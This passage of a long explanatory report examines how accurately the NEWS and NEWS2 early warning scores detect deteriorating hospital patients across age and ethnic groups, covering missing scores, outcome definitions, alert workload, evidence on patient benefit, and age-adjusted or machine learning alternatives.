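Temperature readings may be affected too. Two of the Nottingham researchers, interviewed for Respiratory Futures' *Pulse oximeter accuracy in different ethnic groups* (2023), cite a study in which forehead thermometers were less likely than oral ones to detect fever in Black patients, with no significant difference in White patients. A fever adds 1 or 2 points to the NEWS score.

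### Patients without a score

Studies can include only patients with recorded scores. Holland and colleagues, who compared death rates across diagnoses in one English hospital, had to exclude 46,185 of 168,506 emergency admissions (27.4%) because they had no NEWS on arrival. The excluded patients were younger (57.8 years on average, against 65.1) and died in hospital less often (2.6% against 4.3%).

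Patients without a recorded score were at lower risk, but there were so many of them that they accounted for about 1,200 deaths, nearly a fifth of all deaths among the hospital's emergency admissions. Some may have died before a nurse could score them, and others may have been receiving end-of-life care. Because these patients had no score, none of their deaths can be counted as one that the score missed.

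Missing scores are rarely random, because staff tend to skip patients who look well. In Sheffield's emergency department, nurses record vital signs for patients they think are at risk of getting worse. In *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025) report that the 27,905 patients without a score in 2022 had a mean age of 44.5, and only 6.8% were admitted to a hospital bed.

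Leaving out patients with missing scores affects the results for young adults most. Most of the young adults left out would have scored 0 or 1 and gone home, so without them a low score looks more dangerous in the young than it is. This narrows the apparent gap in risk between younger and older patients with the same score, and can hide it. It also removes the patients who are easiest to rank, which lowers the AUROC in the young and can create a difference in AUROC between age groups.

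Missing scores matter much less when a hospital looks at every score during the stay than when it relies on the first. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds*, examined 100,362 admissions to a Birmingham hospital. About 22% had no NEWS2 at any point on a ward, but nearly all of these admissions lasted less than 12 hours, and only 29 ended in death or involved intensive care.

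Using every score also has a drawback, because nurses measure sick patients more often. The Birmingham patients had 4.5 scores a day on average, but nine in the 24 hours before they died or went to intensive care. The AUROC was 0.85 when Pankhurst and colleagues used all the scores and 0.78 when they used only the first from each day. If nurses measure one group more often than another, a study of all scores may find a difference in accuracy that is partly due to how often patients were measured.

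A patient's group can also be missing from the records. In the Nottingham study of transfers to intensive care, 205 of the 748 patients had no recorded ethnicity. They took 29 breaths a minute on average, closer to the rate for Black and Asian patients than to the rate for White patients. If many of them were Black or Asian, the comparison left out a large part of those groups.

### Who counts as having deteriorated

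As with the oldest patients in Rome, a study that measures deterioration by transfers to intensive care will miss a frail patient who becomes dangerously ill but recovers on the ward. If her NEWS was 8 at the time, the study will count the alert as false.

Pankhurst and colleagues dealt with this by excluding every score taken while a patient had a decision against attempting resuscitation, since such patients seldom go to intensive care. This makes the outcome consistent but removes most of the deaths, because 943 of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care (88%) were in patients with such a decision. For the first score of each day, that left 715 events, 561 of them admissions to intensive care. The resulting accuracy figures describe patients for whom full treatment was an option. They give little information about how NEWS2 works in the frailest patients, who make up about 13% of those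 in the hospital at any given time.

Counting only deaths avoids the doctor's decision about intensive care, but some deaths are unavoidable whatever staff do, and many patients survive only because they got urgent treatment. Goodacre and colleagues therefore tested NEWS2 against the need for that treatment. They drew a random sample of 4,000 adults who attended the Sheffield department in 2022 and had a recorded score. Nine emergency doctors had agreed a list of 34 treatments likely to be time-critical, such as emergency surgery, help with breathing, and antibiotics for an infection causing organ failure. A research nurse picked out 704 patients who might have needed one of these. Two specialists then judged each case without seeing the NEWS2 total, and agreed closely with each other.

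Of 3,990 patients in the analysis, 164 needed time-critical treatment and 71 died within seven days. In total, 195 patients had at least one of these outcomes, so 40 had both. A study that measured only deaths would have counted the other 124 patients who needed time-critical treatment as not having deteriorated, and 31 of the 71 deaths were in patients who didn't need such treatment.

NEWS2 predicted the need for treatment less well than it predicted death (AUROC 0.807 versus 0.865), though the difference could be due to chance. A threshold of 5 had a sensitivity of 52% and a PPV of 26% for needing treatment. It missed 14 of the 66 patients who needed antibiotics for severe infection, but 18 of the 21 who needed emergency surgery and all five who needed a limb-threatening fracture or dislocation put back in place. Patients with such injuries seldom die within a week, so a study that measured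 only deaths would count few of them as missed.

This outcome is better suited to comparing groups because it includes patients who should have had a treatment but didn't get it. It still depends on judgment. A patient who needed urgent treatment, never received it and recovered anyway would probably not have come to the nurse's attention. The specialists counted only treatment they considered appropriate, so a frail patient would not count if they thought surgery unwise. They could also see the vital signs, which may have influenced them.

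The method is laborious, and the sample was too small to compare ethnic groups. It included 164 Black patients, and at the average rate only about seven of them would have needed time-critical treatment.

### Patients whom staff treat in time

An early warning score is meant to prompt care that prevents deterioration. For example, a nurse records a score of 7, the critical care team arrives within minutes, and fluids and antibiotics prevent a cardiac arrest. In the data, this patient scored 7 and did not deteriorate, so she is counted as a false alarm. The better the response, the more patients are counted this way, and the lower the score's measured sensitivity and PPV.

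Few studies can show how much a score's measured accuracy falls because treatment after an alert prevents the predicted event. Data from Birmingham allow a partial test, because staff there recorded NEWS2 while the hospital's alerts still ran on an older score. For the first score of each day, a NEWS2 threshold of 5 had a sensitivity of only 46%, and staff would have had to assess 52 patients to find one who died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. Treatment after NEWS2 alerts can't explain these poor results, but alerts from the older score may have had some influence, since it used much the same vital signs and would have brought help to many of the same patients.

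Counting the need for treatment as an outcome, as Goodacre and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem. A patient who scores 7, receives urgent treatment and survives then counts as a correct prediction.

### How an audit can get the wrong answer

Suppose that 100 patients in a group would deteriorate within 24 hours if nobody intervened, and that 70 of them reach a score of 5. The table shows the sensitivity an audit would find with different kinds of error in the records. The numbers are invented.

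| What happens | True sensitivity | Events the audit counts | Of these, scored 5 or more | Sensitivity in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records are complete and correct | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Nurses record no score for 15 patients who look well and then deteriorate | 70% | 85 | 70 | 82% |
| 40 patients survive on the ward without an offer of intensive care, 20 of whom had scored 5 or more | 70% | 60 | 50 | 83% |
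| Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the deteriorations | 70% | 65 | 35 | 54% |
| Oximeters read too high, so 10 patients stay below 5 and doctors don't transfer them | 60% | 90 | 60 | 67% |

A hospital that compared White patients in the first row with Black patients in the last would find sensitivities of 70% and 67%, and would probably put the gap down to chance. The true figures are 70% and 60%. The faulty readings that lowered the scores also kept doctors from transferring ten of the patients, so these missed cases were not counted in the outcome. If those ten had died within the 24 hours, the audit would have counted them and found the full difference.

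An audit can also find a gap that isn't there. Suppose the score flags 70% of the patients in each of two groups who would deteriorate without treatment. If staff respond to alerts well enough to prevent half of the flagged deteriorations in one group but none in the other, the audit will find that the score caught 54% in the first group and 70% in the second. The score will look worse in the group with better care because the audit doesn't count deteriorations that staff prevented.

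This makes the American comparison, in which NEWS ranked Black and White patients about equally well, less reassuring. Its outcome included transfers to intensive care, and the doctors who decided on them would usually have seen the same oximeter readings that went into the score. If some Black patients with low oxygen had low scores and were transferred late or not at all, the study would have counted many of those scores as correct predictions of no deterioration.

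Using the need for treatment as the outcome wouldn't solve this, because specialists who review the notes see the same readings. Arterial blood tests would solve it, but doctors on ordinary wards order them mainly for patients they are already worried about, so patients whose readings look normal are the least likely to have one.

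## What happens to patients when a score is less accurate for their group?

Suppose two groups of 1,000 hospital patients each include 40 who will deteriorate within 24 hours. The score has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90% in group A, and a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 70% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged | 30 | 22 |
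| Missed | 10 | 18 |
| False alarms | 96 | 288 |
| All alerts | 126 | 310 |
| Alerts for each deteriorating patient found | 4 | 14 |
| Risk in patients not flagged | 10/874 = 1.1% | 18/690 = 2.6% |

Staff miss 8 more patients in group B than in group A and respond to three times as many false alarms. The event rate is the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. Vital signs predict deterioration less accurately in group B.

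A score's errors for a group are often mainly in one direction, either too high or too low. Pulse oximeters that read too high lower the score, so staff miss more deteriorating patients but answer fewer false alarms. A naturally low blood pressure, common in young women, raises the score and has the opposite effect. Among the Norwegian patients with COVID-19, a threshold of 5 missed a larger share of deaths in frail patients than in other patients, but the false alarm rates were about the same.

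### From the chart to the bedside

A patient who is about to deteriorate but scores 4 may wait four to six hours for her next measurements instead of one hour, and staff don't have to call a doctor. That wait may be too long, because a quarter of the Californian patients who reached a score of 6 and later died or went to intensive care did so within about three hours of reaching that score. Deterioration on general wards often goes unnoticed for long periods, according to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, and the delay can lead to preventable cardiac arrests.

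Not all of the 8 extra patients missed in group B would be harmed as a result. Staff might notice some of them anyway, and others would have died or recovered regardless of when help came. If nurses noticed half of them unprompted, and earlier treatment would have saved one in five of the rest, the less accurate score would lead to about one extra death per 1,000 patients. Those two fractions are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured them for any subgroup, so a gap in sensitivity can't be converted directly into deaths.

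False alarms do harm less directly. Each one takes a nurse or doctor away from other patients. The flagged patient is measured hourly, even at night, and may get treatment she doesn't need. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied two ward areas of a British hospital that began sending abnormal vital signs automatically to a rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways.

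Staff who answer many false alarms may also start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Prognostic accuracy of the Hamilton Early Warning Score (HEWS)* compared NEWS2 with HEWS, a Canadian score, in patients whom a rapid response team had already assessed. At a threshold of 5, the two scores had similar sensitivity for death in hospital, but NEWS2 had much lower specificity, so it might add to alarm fatigue.

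Hospitals try to limit the problem by suppressing repeat alerts. Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina mute further alerts about the same patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. Under a rule like that, alerts would be muted more of the time for patients in group B than for those in group A, and a patient who got worse an hour after a false alarm might not set off another alert. This is an inference, and no study seems to have tested whether staff respond more slowly to alerts in a group with more false alarms.

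A low score can also do harm if it makes staff less watchful than they would have been without a chart. An unflagged patient in group B is more than twice as likely to deteriorate as one in group A, but both get the same routine care.

### Staff time at a threshold of 5

Pankhurst and colleagues estimated how much staff time the NEWS2 thresholds would require at the 1,269-bed Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham, assuming each response takes one clinician an hour. The workload depended heavily on whether staff responded to every high score or only once a day for each patient.

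| Scores that bring a clinician | Alerts per 100 patients per day, threshold 5 | Full-time clinicians needed per 100 patients, threshold 5 | Alerts per 100 patients per day, threshold 7 | Full-time clinicians needed per 100 patients, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient's first score of the day | 5.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Each patient's highest score of the day | 12.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
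| Every score | 37.6 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 2.7 |

At the study's rate of one hour per response, clinicians would spend 310 hours on group B in the example to find 22 deteriorating patients, and 126 hours on group A to find 30.

The one-hour figure is probably too high for many reviews at a score of 5. It comes from a Dutch surgical ward where a critical care team responded, which is closer to the response NEWS2 prescribes at a score of 7. Even if each review took half an hour, answering every score of 5 or more would occupy about four full-time clinicians per 100 patients. In practice, staff cope as they did on the Nottingham respiratory ward, where most high scores did not lead to an urgent medical review.

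The Birmingham alerts also missed most of the patients they were meant to identify. When Pankhurst and colleagues used the first score of each day, a threshold of 5 caught fewer than half of the deaths and intensive care admissions in the next 24 hours. A threshold of 7 caught 26%, with one event for every 25 patients flagged. Around these thresholds, raising sensitivity by 10 percentage points roughly doubled the number of alerts.

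Pankhurst and colleagues' results look worse than those from other hospitals, partly because they left out patients with a decision against resuscitation, who account for most ward deaths, and partly because they counted only one score a day. They argue that a daily score is closer to how a hospital screens patients between ward rounds. They could not support applying the threshold of 5 uniformly across their hospital, because answering the alerts would compete with other ways of finding sick patients, such as ward rounds.

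Of the hospital's emergency patients, 14% were South Asian, 5% were Black, and about a third in total were not recorded as White. Pankhurst and colleagues give no accuracy figures by ethnic group. If Black patients had 5% of the 580 events in the main analysis, that would be about 29 events, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

### How much one point matters

The Birmingham figures can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of a 1-point error in a group's scores. If every score were 1 point too low, a threshold of 5 would flag only patients who should have scored 6 or more, and if every score were 1 point too high, it would flag everyone who should have scored 4 or more.

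| First score of the day | Alerts at a threshold of 5 | Events flagged, out of 580 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13,793 | 268 (46%) |
| 1 point too low | 7,252 | 216 (37%) |
| 1 point too high | 26,484 | 318 (55%) |

Changing every score by one point would nearly halve or nearly double the number of alerts. No real group has every score wrong by the same amount, and the oximeter error would change only some patients' totals. But many patients score close to the threshold of 5. The first score of the day was exactly 4 on 12,691 occasions, almost as often as it was 5 or more.

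Sepsis care depends on the same cut-offs. NHS England extended NEWS2 to sepsis screening in 2019, and patients who scored 5 or more were then meant to be assessed by a senior decision-maker. Researchers had derived that threshold from patients who already had signs of sepsis, and Pankhurst and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that nobody had directly tested it for sepsis screening. NICE's sepsis guideline now also uses NEWS2 thresholds to decide how soon patients should get antibiotics.

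Suppose two patients have the same chest infection, and both are breathing 22 times a minute with an SpO2 of 95% on air. The younger one has a pulse of 115 and a temperature of 38.5°C, and scores 6. The older one's body responds less strongly, so his pulse is 88 and his temperature 37.2°C, and he scores 3. The younger patient gets an urgent review, while a nurse decides whether the older one needs a doctor. The older patient may also wait longer for antibiotics, although he is probably more likely to die.

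A low score can also lead to a patient being sent home. For example, one proposal would use a NEWS below 4 to select emergency patients for same-day care. NHS England's service specification, *Same day emergency care*, sets no national cut-off, and hospitals choose their own. Some use a NEWS2 below 5 for medical patients, and the referring specialist discusses higher scores with a senior clinician where appropriate.

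Older patients who reach any of these cut-offs will on average be at higher risk than younger patients who do, because the same NEWS is associated with a higher risk of death at older ages.

The cut-off is only one check. NHS England also excludes unstable patients and makes suitability a clinical decision. It expects same-day units to admit 20–30% of the patients they see, so a patient referred to one may still be admitted. Rules from February 2026 for a related type of emergency unit, reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, require staff to record vital signs before transferring a patient and to send anyone who deteriorates back to the emergency department. These rules help least when a patient's illness doesn't show in their vital signs. No study seems to have counted how many patients came to harm because a low NEWS led staff to send them to same-day care.

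### Does acting on the score save lives?

When the score misses a deteriorating patient, that patient loses whatever benefit the alert would have brought. How much a group loses from lower sensitivity therefore depends on how many lives urgent reviews at a score of 5 save, and the evidence that they save lives is weak. Even if they save few, a low score could still harm patients by falsely reassuring staff.

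Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies that compared care with and without NEWS or NEWS2. In the 11 studies they could pool, patients had lower odds of dying when hospitals used the score (odds ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). That would be about 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Most of the apparent benefit came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it introduced NEWS, with no control group. Many of these compared different times of year, and death rates can change for reasons unrelated to NEWS. When Scott and colleagues excluded studies published only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the confidence interval included 1, which means no effect. They rated the evidence as low certainty.

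The one randomized trial, with 69,656 patients in Belgian hospitals, found no reduction in unexpected deaths. Nurses in the intervention hospitals had four hours of training and used NEWS with a standard way of reporting concerns. An English study of 13 million patients also found no difference in deaths, with an odds ratio of 1.00. But it compared hospitals that used NEWS with hospitals that used other warning scores, so it can't show whether using a score is better than using none.

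Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies of early warning scores in general. The scores predicted short-term deaths moderately to very well, but the randomized evidence suggested that using them made little or no difference to deaths or serious adverse events.

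How staff respond to the score may explain part of the gap between its good prediction and its uncertain benefit to patients. Scott and colleagues cite research in which staff often didn't follow the escalation rules because of fear, hierarchy and low confidence. Deaths fell further in studies that introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with a protocol for calling a rapid response team, than in studies of NEWS alone.

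### Calling the response team automatically

Some hospitals send the alert straight to the response team, so the call no longer depends on a nurse at the bedside. In the British hospital that Subbe and colleagues studied, 8.1% of patients (173 of 2,139) died before the change and 6.5% (147 of 2,263) died after it. This was another before-and-after comparison, and doctors also recorded more decisions against resuscitation after the change.

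A much larger study by Thomas Nahass and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covers 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine learning score built into a common record system. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the tool recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted the response team when a patient's score reached the top category. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospitals first adjusted the tool because it was too sensitive, then set the top category at 60 or above.

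The share of high-risk stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the share ending in death fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for patients' risk and by 18% after it, which suggests that patients in the later period were somewhat less ill to begin with. Rutgers Health credits the whole programme, including staff education, and quotes one of the researchers as saying that an algorithm alone did not produce the benefit.

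The study also provides little evidence about patients the index missed. "High-risk" probably meant that a patient had reached the top category. If so, both death rates leave out patients who deteriorated without reaching it, and the result would be the same even if the programme did nothing for a group whose patients the index often missed.

Patient outcomes may improve without a better score. Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic index ranked patients less well than NEWS2 in the Yale hospitals (AUROC 0.808 against 0.831). Pankhurst and colleagues cite a programme at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, in which 30-day deaths fell among patients whom an algorithm had flagged. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely, and there were only 2.8 alerts a day per 100 patients.

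The best evidence that an alert changes what happens to a patient comes from a study of the Epic index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. Patients on either side should be almost equally ill, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. According to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the study covered 9,938 patients, and the alerts reduced the share who had a response team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

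If a score is slightly too low for patients in one group, some of them can fall below the alert threshold, and in this hospital the lack of an alert made a measurable difference. However, the result comes from one hospital and a score other than NEWS, and the outcome combines cardiac arrests with decisions about care.

### Results by subgroup

None of this evidence shows whether a less accurate score led to worse outcomes in any group. Scott and colleagues' protocol allowed them to analyse results by type of patient, but they decided against it because "there were no patient groups of obvious interest". They found no study in which NEWS made outcomes worse, and consider this a reason to keep using it. But this finding applies to average outcomes, and a benefit for most patients could hide worse outcomes in a smaller group whose deterioration the score often misses.

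Pospíšil and colleagues also don't compare how using a score affects older and younger patients or different ethnic groups, though several of the reviews they collected call for testing in older people and other high-risk groups.

For the New Jersey hospitals, the only evidence is a remark in an interview. Andy Anderson, a co-author of the study and the hospital group's chief medical officer, told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the results "basically held up" across age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Southwick gives no figures, though the data could probably support a proper comparison, since nearly half of the patients (48.6%) belonged to minority groups. Figures would be useful because, when Byrd and colleagues studied the same index in the American Midwest, it caught a much smaller share of deteriorations in patients under 60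 than in older ones.

Researchers have shown that NEWS misses a larger share of deteriorating patients in some groups, such as surgical patients in Portsmouth, and that low thresholds create a heavy workload. The American threshold study shows that an alert can change a patient's course. We can reasonably infer that these effects together lead to avoidable deaths in a particular group, but nobody has observed this.

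### Can clinical judgment make up for the errors?

The usual reply is that NEWS doesn't replace clinical judgment. The Royal College of Physicians tells staff to call for an urgent review whenever they are worried, whatever the score, and Pospíšil and colleagues conclude that scores should never be used alone. Staff do override the score, as the Nottingham nurses did when they called doctors to patients who scored below 5.

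Judgment works in such cases because the nurse can see the problem, such as a patient struggling to breathe or an oxygen flow that has gone up since the morning. She can't see that a patient's true saturation is 89% when the oximeter reads 94%, and the doctor she might call sees the same reading. She also can't tell from one patient that a score of 4 carries a higher risk at age 85 than at 45. A ward nurse may meet only a few deteriorating patients a month, far too few to notice that the score detects 55% of them in one group and 75% in another.

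Overriding a low score also takes confidence. NEWS was partly meant to spare a junior nurse at night from having to argue for calling a doctor. If the score is too low for her patient's group, she has to argue again, even though the score suggests the patient is fine. The fear and hierarchy that Scott and colleagues describe as barriers to escalation would make this harder.

Overriding a high score is easier but has a different risk. A doctor who knows that a patient's blood pressure is always low can reasonably discount the points for it. But if staff get used to discounting alerts in a whole group, they will also discount some of the true ones. False alarms also leave less time for clinical judgment, since a doctor answering 14 alerts to find one deteriorating patient has less time for a patient whom a nurse is worried about.

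Clinical judgment is a better safeguard when staff have been told exactly where the score goes wrong. For example, the Royal College of Physicians advised calling a senior clinician whenever a patient with COVID-19 needed more oxygen, an instruction a nurse could follow at the bedside. But for frail patients, the evidence on how NEWS2 goes wrong comes mainly from 70 people in one Norwegian hospital, which is too little to support an equally specific instruction.

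## Is it better to adjust the score for each group or keep one score for all?

Adding age and sex to NEWS has modestly improved its warnings about the next 24 hours, and hospitals have good reasons to keep one chart for every adult. Age helps much more in predicting death later in the stay. Scores that follow changes in a patient's measurements, and machine learning models that use more of the patient's record, have clearly outperformed NEWS over 24 hours. The model with the most published evidence was more accurate than NEWS for every group, but it slightly widened the gaps between groups.

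### The case for one score

With one score for all, ambulance crews and hospital staff can interpret a patient's NEWS in the same way. If the crew's chart gave older patients extra points and the hospital's did not, an 85-year-old's score could fall by several points on arrival, and staff might mistake the drop for an improvement. Williams (2024), who led the development of NEWS, calls it "a common language of illness severity" and adds that it allows one system of training for all NHS staff. Shared training matters because wards rely on temporary nurses. According to OCB Media's guide to the NEWS2 online course, the Royal College of Nursing recommends the course for all emergency nurses, including agency nurses.

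Separate charts for older patients, surgical wards and lung disease would also require staff to pick the right one each time. Staff already have to choose between two oxygen scales, and they can get it wrong.

According to Riccalton and colleagues, the reasoning behind NEWS is that a shared approach should bring larger benefits overall than many charts that each work slightly better for their own patients. This is plausible, but the evidence on deaths doesn't confirm it. In the English study of 13 million patients that Scott and colleagues reviewed, hospitals that used NEWS had no fewer deaths than hospitals that used other warning scores.

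The older alternatives have rarely ranked patients by risk better than NEWS, even in the groups they were designed for, such as the patients with suspected infection in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*. This is a good reason not to bring back a collection of local charts.

The reasons for keeping one score are weaker if a computer adds points for age to the measurements nurses already take, because staff would still see one number and wouldn't have to choose a chart. But they could no longer check the total easily by hand, and hospitals without electronic charts couldn't use the system. Forster, McKeever and colleagues noted in *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions Using Patterns* that some NHS trusts were still using paper.

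### Adding age and sex

Candel and colleagues built the International Early Warning Score (IEWS) by reweighting the items in NEWS and adding points for age and sex. They estimated the weights from deaths in hospital among their Dutch emergency patients, and kept close to the NEWS bands for each vital sign because staff already knew them. Patients get no points for age up to 40, then more in steps, reaching 4 points at 66–75, 6 at 81–90 and 7 above 90. Men get 1 point more than women. Unlike in NEWS, patients get no points for fever.

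The Danish patients are the fairer test because Candel and colleagues did not use their data to build the score. The last two columns show the actual odds of death divided by the predicted odds, so 1 is ideal.

| Age | AUROC, NEWS | AUROC, IEWS | Actual ÷ predicted odds, NEWS | Actual ÷ predicted odds, IEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–65 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 66–80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
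| Over 80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.6 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.2 | 0.81 |

Adjusting the score mainly improves calibration. With NEWS, the ratio of actual to predicted odds was about seven times as high in the oldest patients as in the youngest. With IEWS, that ratio differed by at most a factor of 1.6 between any two age bands.

The overall AUROC rose by 0.05, but it rose by less within each age band and fell slightly in patients over 80. Much of the overall improvement therefore comes from ranking older patients above younger ones. Age points do little to rank patients over 80 against each other, because nearly all of them get 6 or 7. Among the emergency patients in Rome aged 80 and over, IEWS also predicted death or intensive care within 24 hours no better than plain NEWS.

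IEWS could still improve decisions about a mixed group of patients. About 24 in every 1,000 Dutch emergency patients died in hospital. If staff acted when the predicted risk reached 5%, IEWS would identify three to four more of those 24 deaths than NEWS (about 15% of them) without raising more false alarms.

A hospital that adopted IEWS couldn't keep the threshold of 5, because an 85-year-old with normal vital signs scores 6. In one example, Candel and colleagues set separate cut-offs for each age band, at two and three times the death rate of that band's low scorers. Older patients then need a higher absolute risk than younger ones to count as high-risk, which partly offsets the age points.

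How much age adds depends on the prediction window. Faisal, Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of externally validated enhanced computer-aided versions*, compared the first NEWS on its own with a computer model for emergency medical patients in Yorkshire and the Humber. The model added age, sex, the separate vital signs and diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two blood pressure readings. These are the AUROCs for the 35,807 admissions in York that they used to build it:

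| Death within | NEWS alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 48 hours | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 72 hours | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| The whole stay | 0.74 | 0.82 |

For the whole stay, adding age and sex alone raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.808, and Faisal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to age. The pattern was similar in 35,161 admissions to other hospitals in the region. Patients who die within a day usually have very abnormal vital signs already, so knowing their age adds little. Only 222 patients in York died within 24 hours, so a small benefit from age would be hard to measure precisely.

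Much of the interest in adding age to scores for infection also comes from predicting outcomes over longer windows. In *Adding age and sex to improve adverse outcome prediction in suspected infection*, Turgman, Boelens and colleagues (2026) predicted death within 30 days or intensive care at any time in the stay. Adding age and sex to NEWS raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71 in Amsterdam and from 0.68 to 0.75 in Boston.

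A hospital would therefore gain little from adding age to the score that triggers urgent reviews on its wards. The case for adding age is stronger when staff decide who can go home or to same-day care, because those decisions depend on the patient's risk over the following days as well as that night.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A hospital could also leave the chart alone and ask staff to respond at a lower total in groups where the same score carries a higher risk. Suppose one group's odds of deteriorating are k times as high as another's at every score, and each extra point multiplies the odds by m. The higher-risk group then reaches any given risk earlier by this number of points:

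ln k ÷ ln m

In Forster and colleagues' respiratory patients, each additional NEWS2 point multiplied the odds of death within 24 hours by about 1.7. If one group had twice the odds of another at the same score, it would reach the same risk at a score about 1.3 points lower (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.7). Because scores are whole numbers, lowering that group's threshold from 5 to 4 would correct most of the difference, and lowering it to 3 would overcorrect it.

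Lower thresholds create a lot of work. On the Portsmouth surgical wards, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would have triggered roughly 50 extra alerts for each additional set of measurements flagged before a deterioration.

Hospitals also have to decide whether thresholds should equalize sensitivity or risk across groups. For the Portsmouth surgical patients, both aims supported a lower threshold, but they can conflict when event rates differ between groups. Raising the threshold in a low-risk group makes its alerts more reliable, but staff then miss more of the group's deteriorating patients.

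Setting a separate threshold also takes many recorded events. A single hospital may have only a few dozen in a small ethnic group, and a threshold based on so few could easily be a point too high or too low.

### Scores for one illness

Researchers in Nottingham built a score for respiratory patients that accounts for changes in their measurements. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* describes its 38 inputs, which include the change since the last measurement, the average and spread of the last five, and six levels of oxygen instead of a yes or no. The researchers built the score on admissions from 2015 to 2019 and tested it on those from 2020. The score's AUROC for death or intensive care within 24 hours was 0.906, compared with 0.857 for NEWS2.

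A NEWS2 of 5 had a sensitivity of 74%, and false alarms made up 16.5% of all measurement sets. The dynamic score cut false alarms to 11.1% at the same sensitivity, and raised sensitivity to 82% at the same specificity.

The researchers also tested the dynamic score against the need for urgent treatment within four hours, which two doctors judged from the notes. Of 347 such events, only the dynamic score detected 12, only NEWS2 detected 4, and both missed 16. The researchers chose mostly very ill patients for this test, so the false alarm rates wouldn't apply to an ordinary ward.

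In the version of the score that predicts the need for urgent treatment, a fast pulse counts for less if the patient's recent average was also high, and a low blood pressure counts for less if it has been low all along. This would probably help a healthy young woman with naturally low blood pressure, without a separate rule for young women. But some of the inputs need at least three sets of measurements, and the researchers left out each patient's first two sets. The method therefore can't help on arrival, which is when NEWS misjudged older patients' risk in the study by Candel and colleagues.

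The improvement may come from tracking changes over time rather than from tailoring the score to lung disease. A similar method raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80 in patients recovering from heart surgery. This suggests that a hospital might gain more from adding trends to a single score for everyone than from building a separate score for each illness.

Forster and colleagues tested a much simpler version that staff could calculate on paper. They added the highest NEWS2 of the previous 24 hours to the latest one and set the alert threshold at a total of 12. Compared with a threshold of 5 on NEWS2 alone, this gave 9.2% fewer alerts in respiratory patients, and 11.2% fewer in those with COPD, without lowering sensitivity for death within 24 hours. However, a patient whose score jumped from 1 to 9 would total only 10 and could be missed, unless the latest score also counts towards the 24-hour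 maximum.

COVID-19 and its treatment changed quickly, so scores with weights based on death rates from before vaccination are unlikely to fit patients now. Several of the modified versions of NEWS2 that Riccalton and colleagues reviewed were for COVID-19 patients, and three of the studies had only 184, 219 and 725 patients.

Adding information that the chart leaves out, such as how much oxygen a patient receives, may remain useful for longer. One of the reviewed studies replaced the yes-or-no oxygen item with points graded by the amount of oxygen in 3,704 patients with COVID-19 or influenza. The new score predicted cardiac arrest, intensive care or death within 24 hours better than NEWS2. Forster and colleagues found no significant gain from graded oxygen points in their respiratory patients, but their study included few deaths.

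### Machine learning and the gaps between groups

In the large American comparison, Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 ranked patients better than NEWS and gave fewer false alarms. At its lower threshold, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a PPV of 9.0%, compared with 49.7% and 5.4% for a NEWS of 5. Staff would therefore answer more than a third fewer alerts and catch slightly more deteriorations. The median warning time was about the same, at 16 hours for eCARTv5 and 17 for NEWS.

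The model ranked patients better than NEWS in every group, but the gaps between groups didn't shrink. The difference in AUROC between the best and worst age bands was 0.039 for the model and 0.021 for NEWS, and the difference between racial groups was 0.048 for the model and 0.039 for NEWS. The improvement over NEWS was larger for patients aged 18–33 than for those aged 79 and over.

eCARTv5 has a wider gap in AUROC between racial groups than NEWS, but this is a poor reason to reject it. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had the lowest AUROC under eCARTv5, at 0.814, which was still higher than NEWS achieved in any racial group. A hospital that kept NEWS would rank risk less accurately in every racial group. These comparisons cover only the AUROC, so one group could still have more missed cases at the alert threshold.

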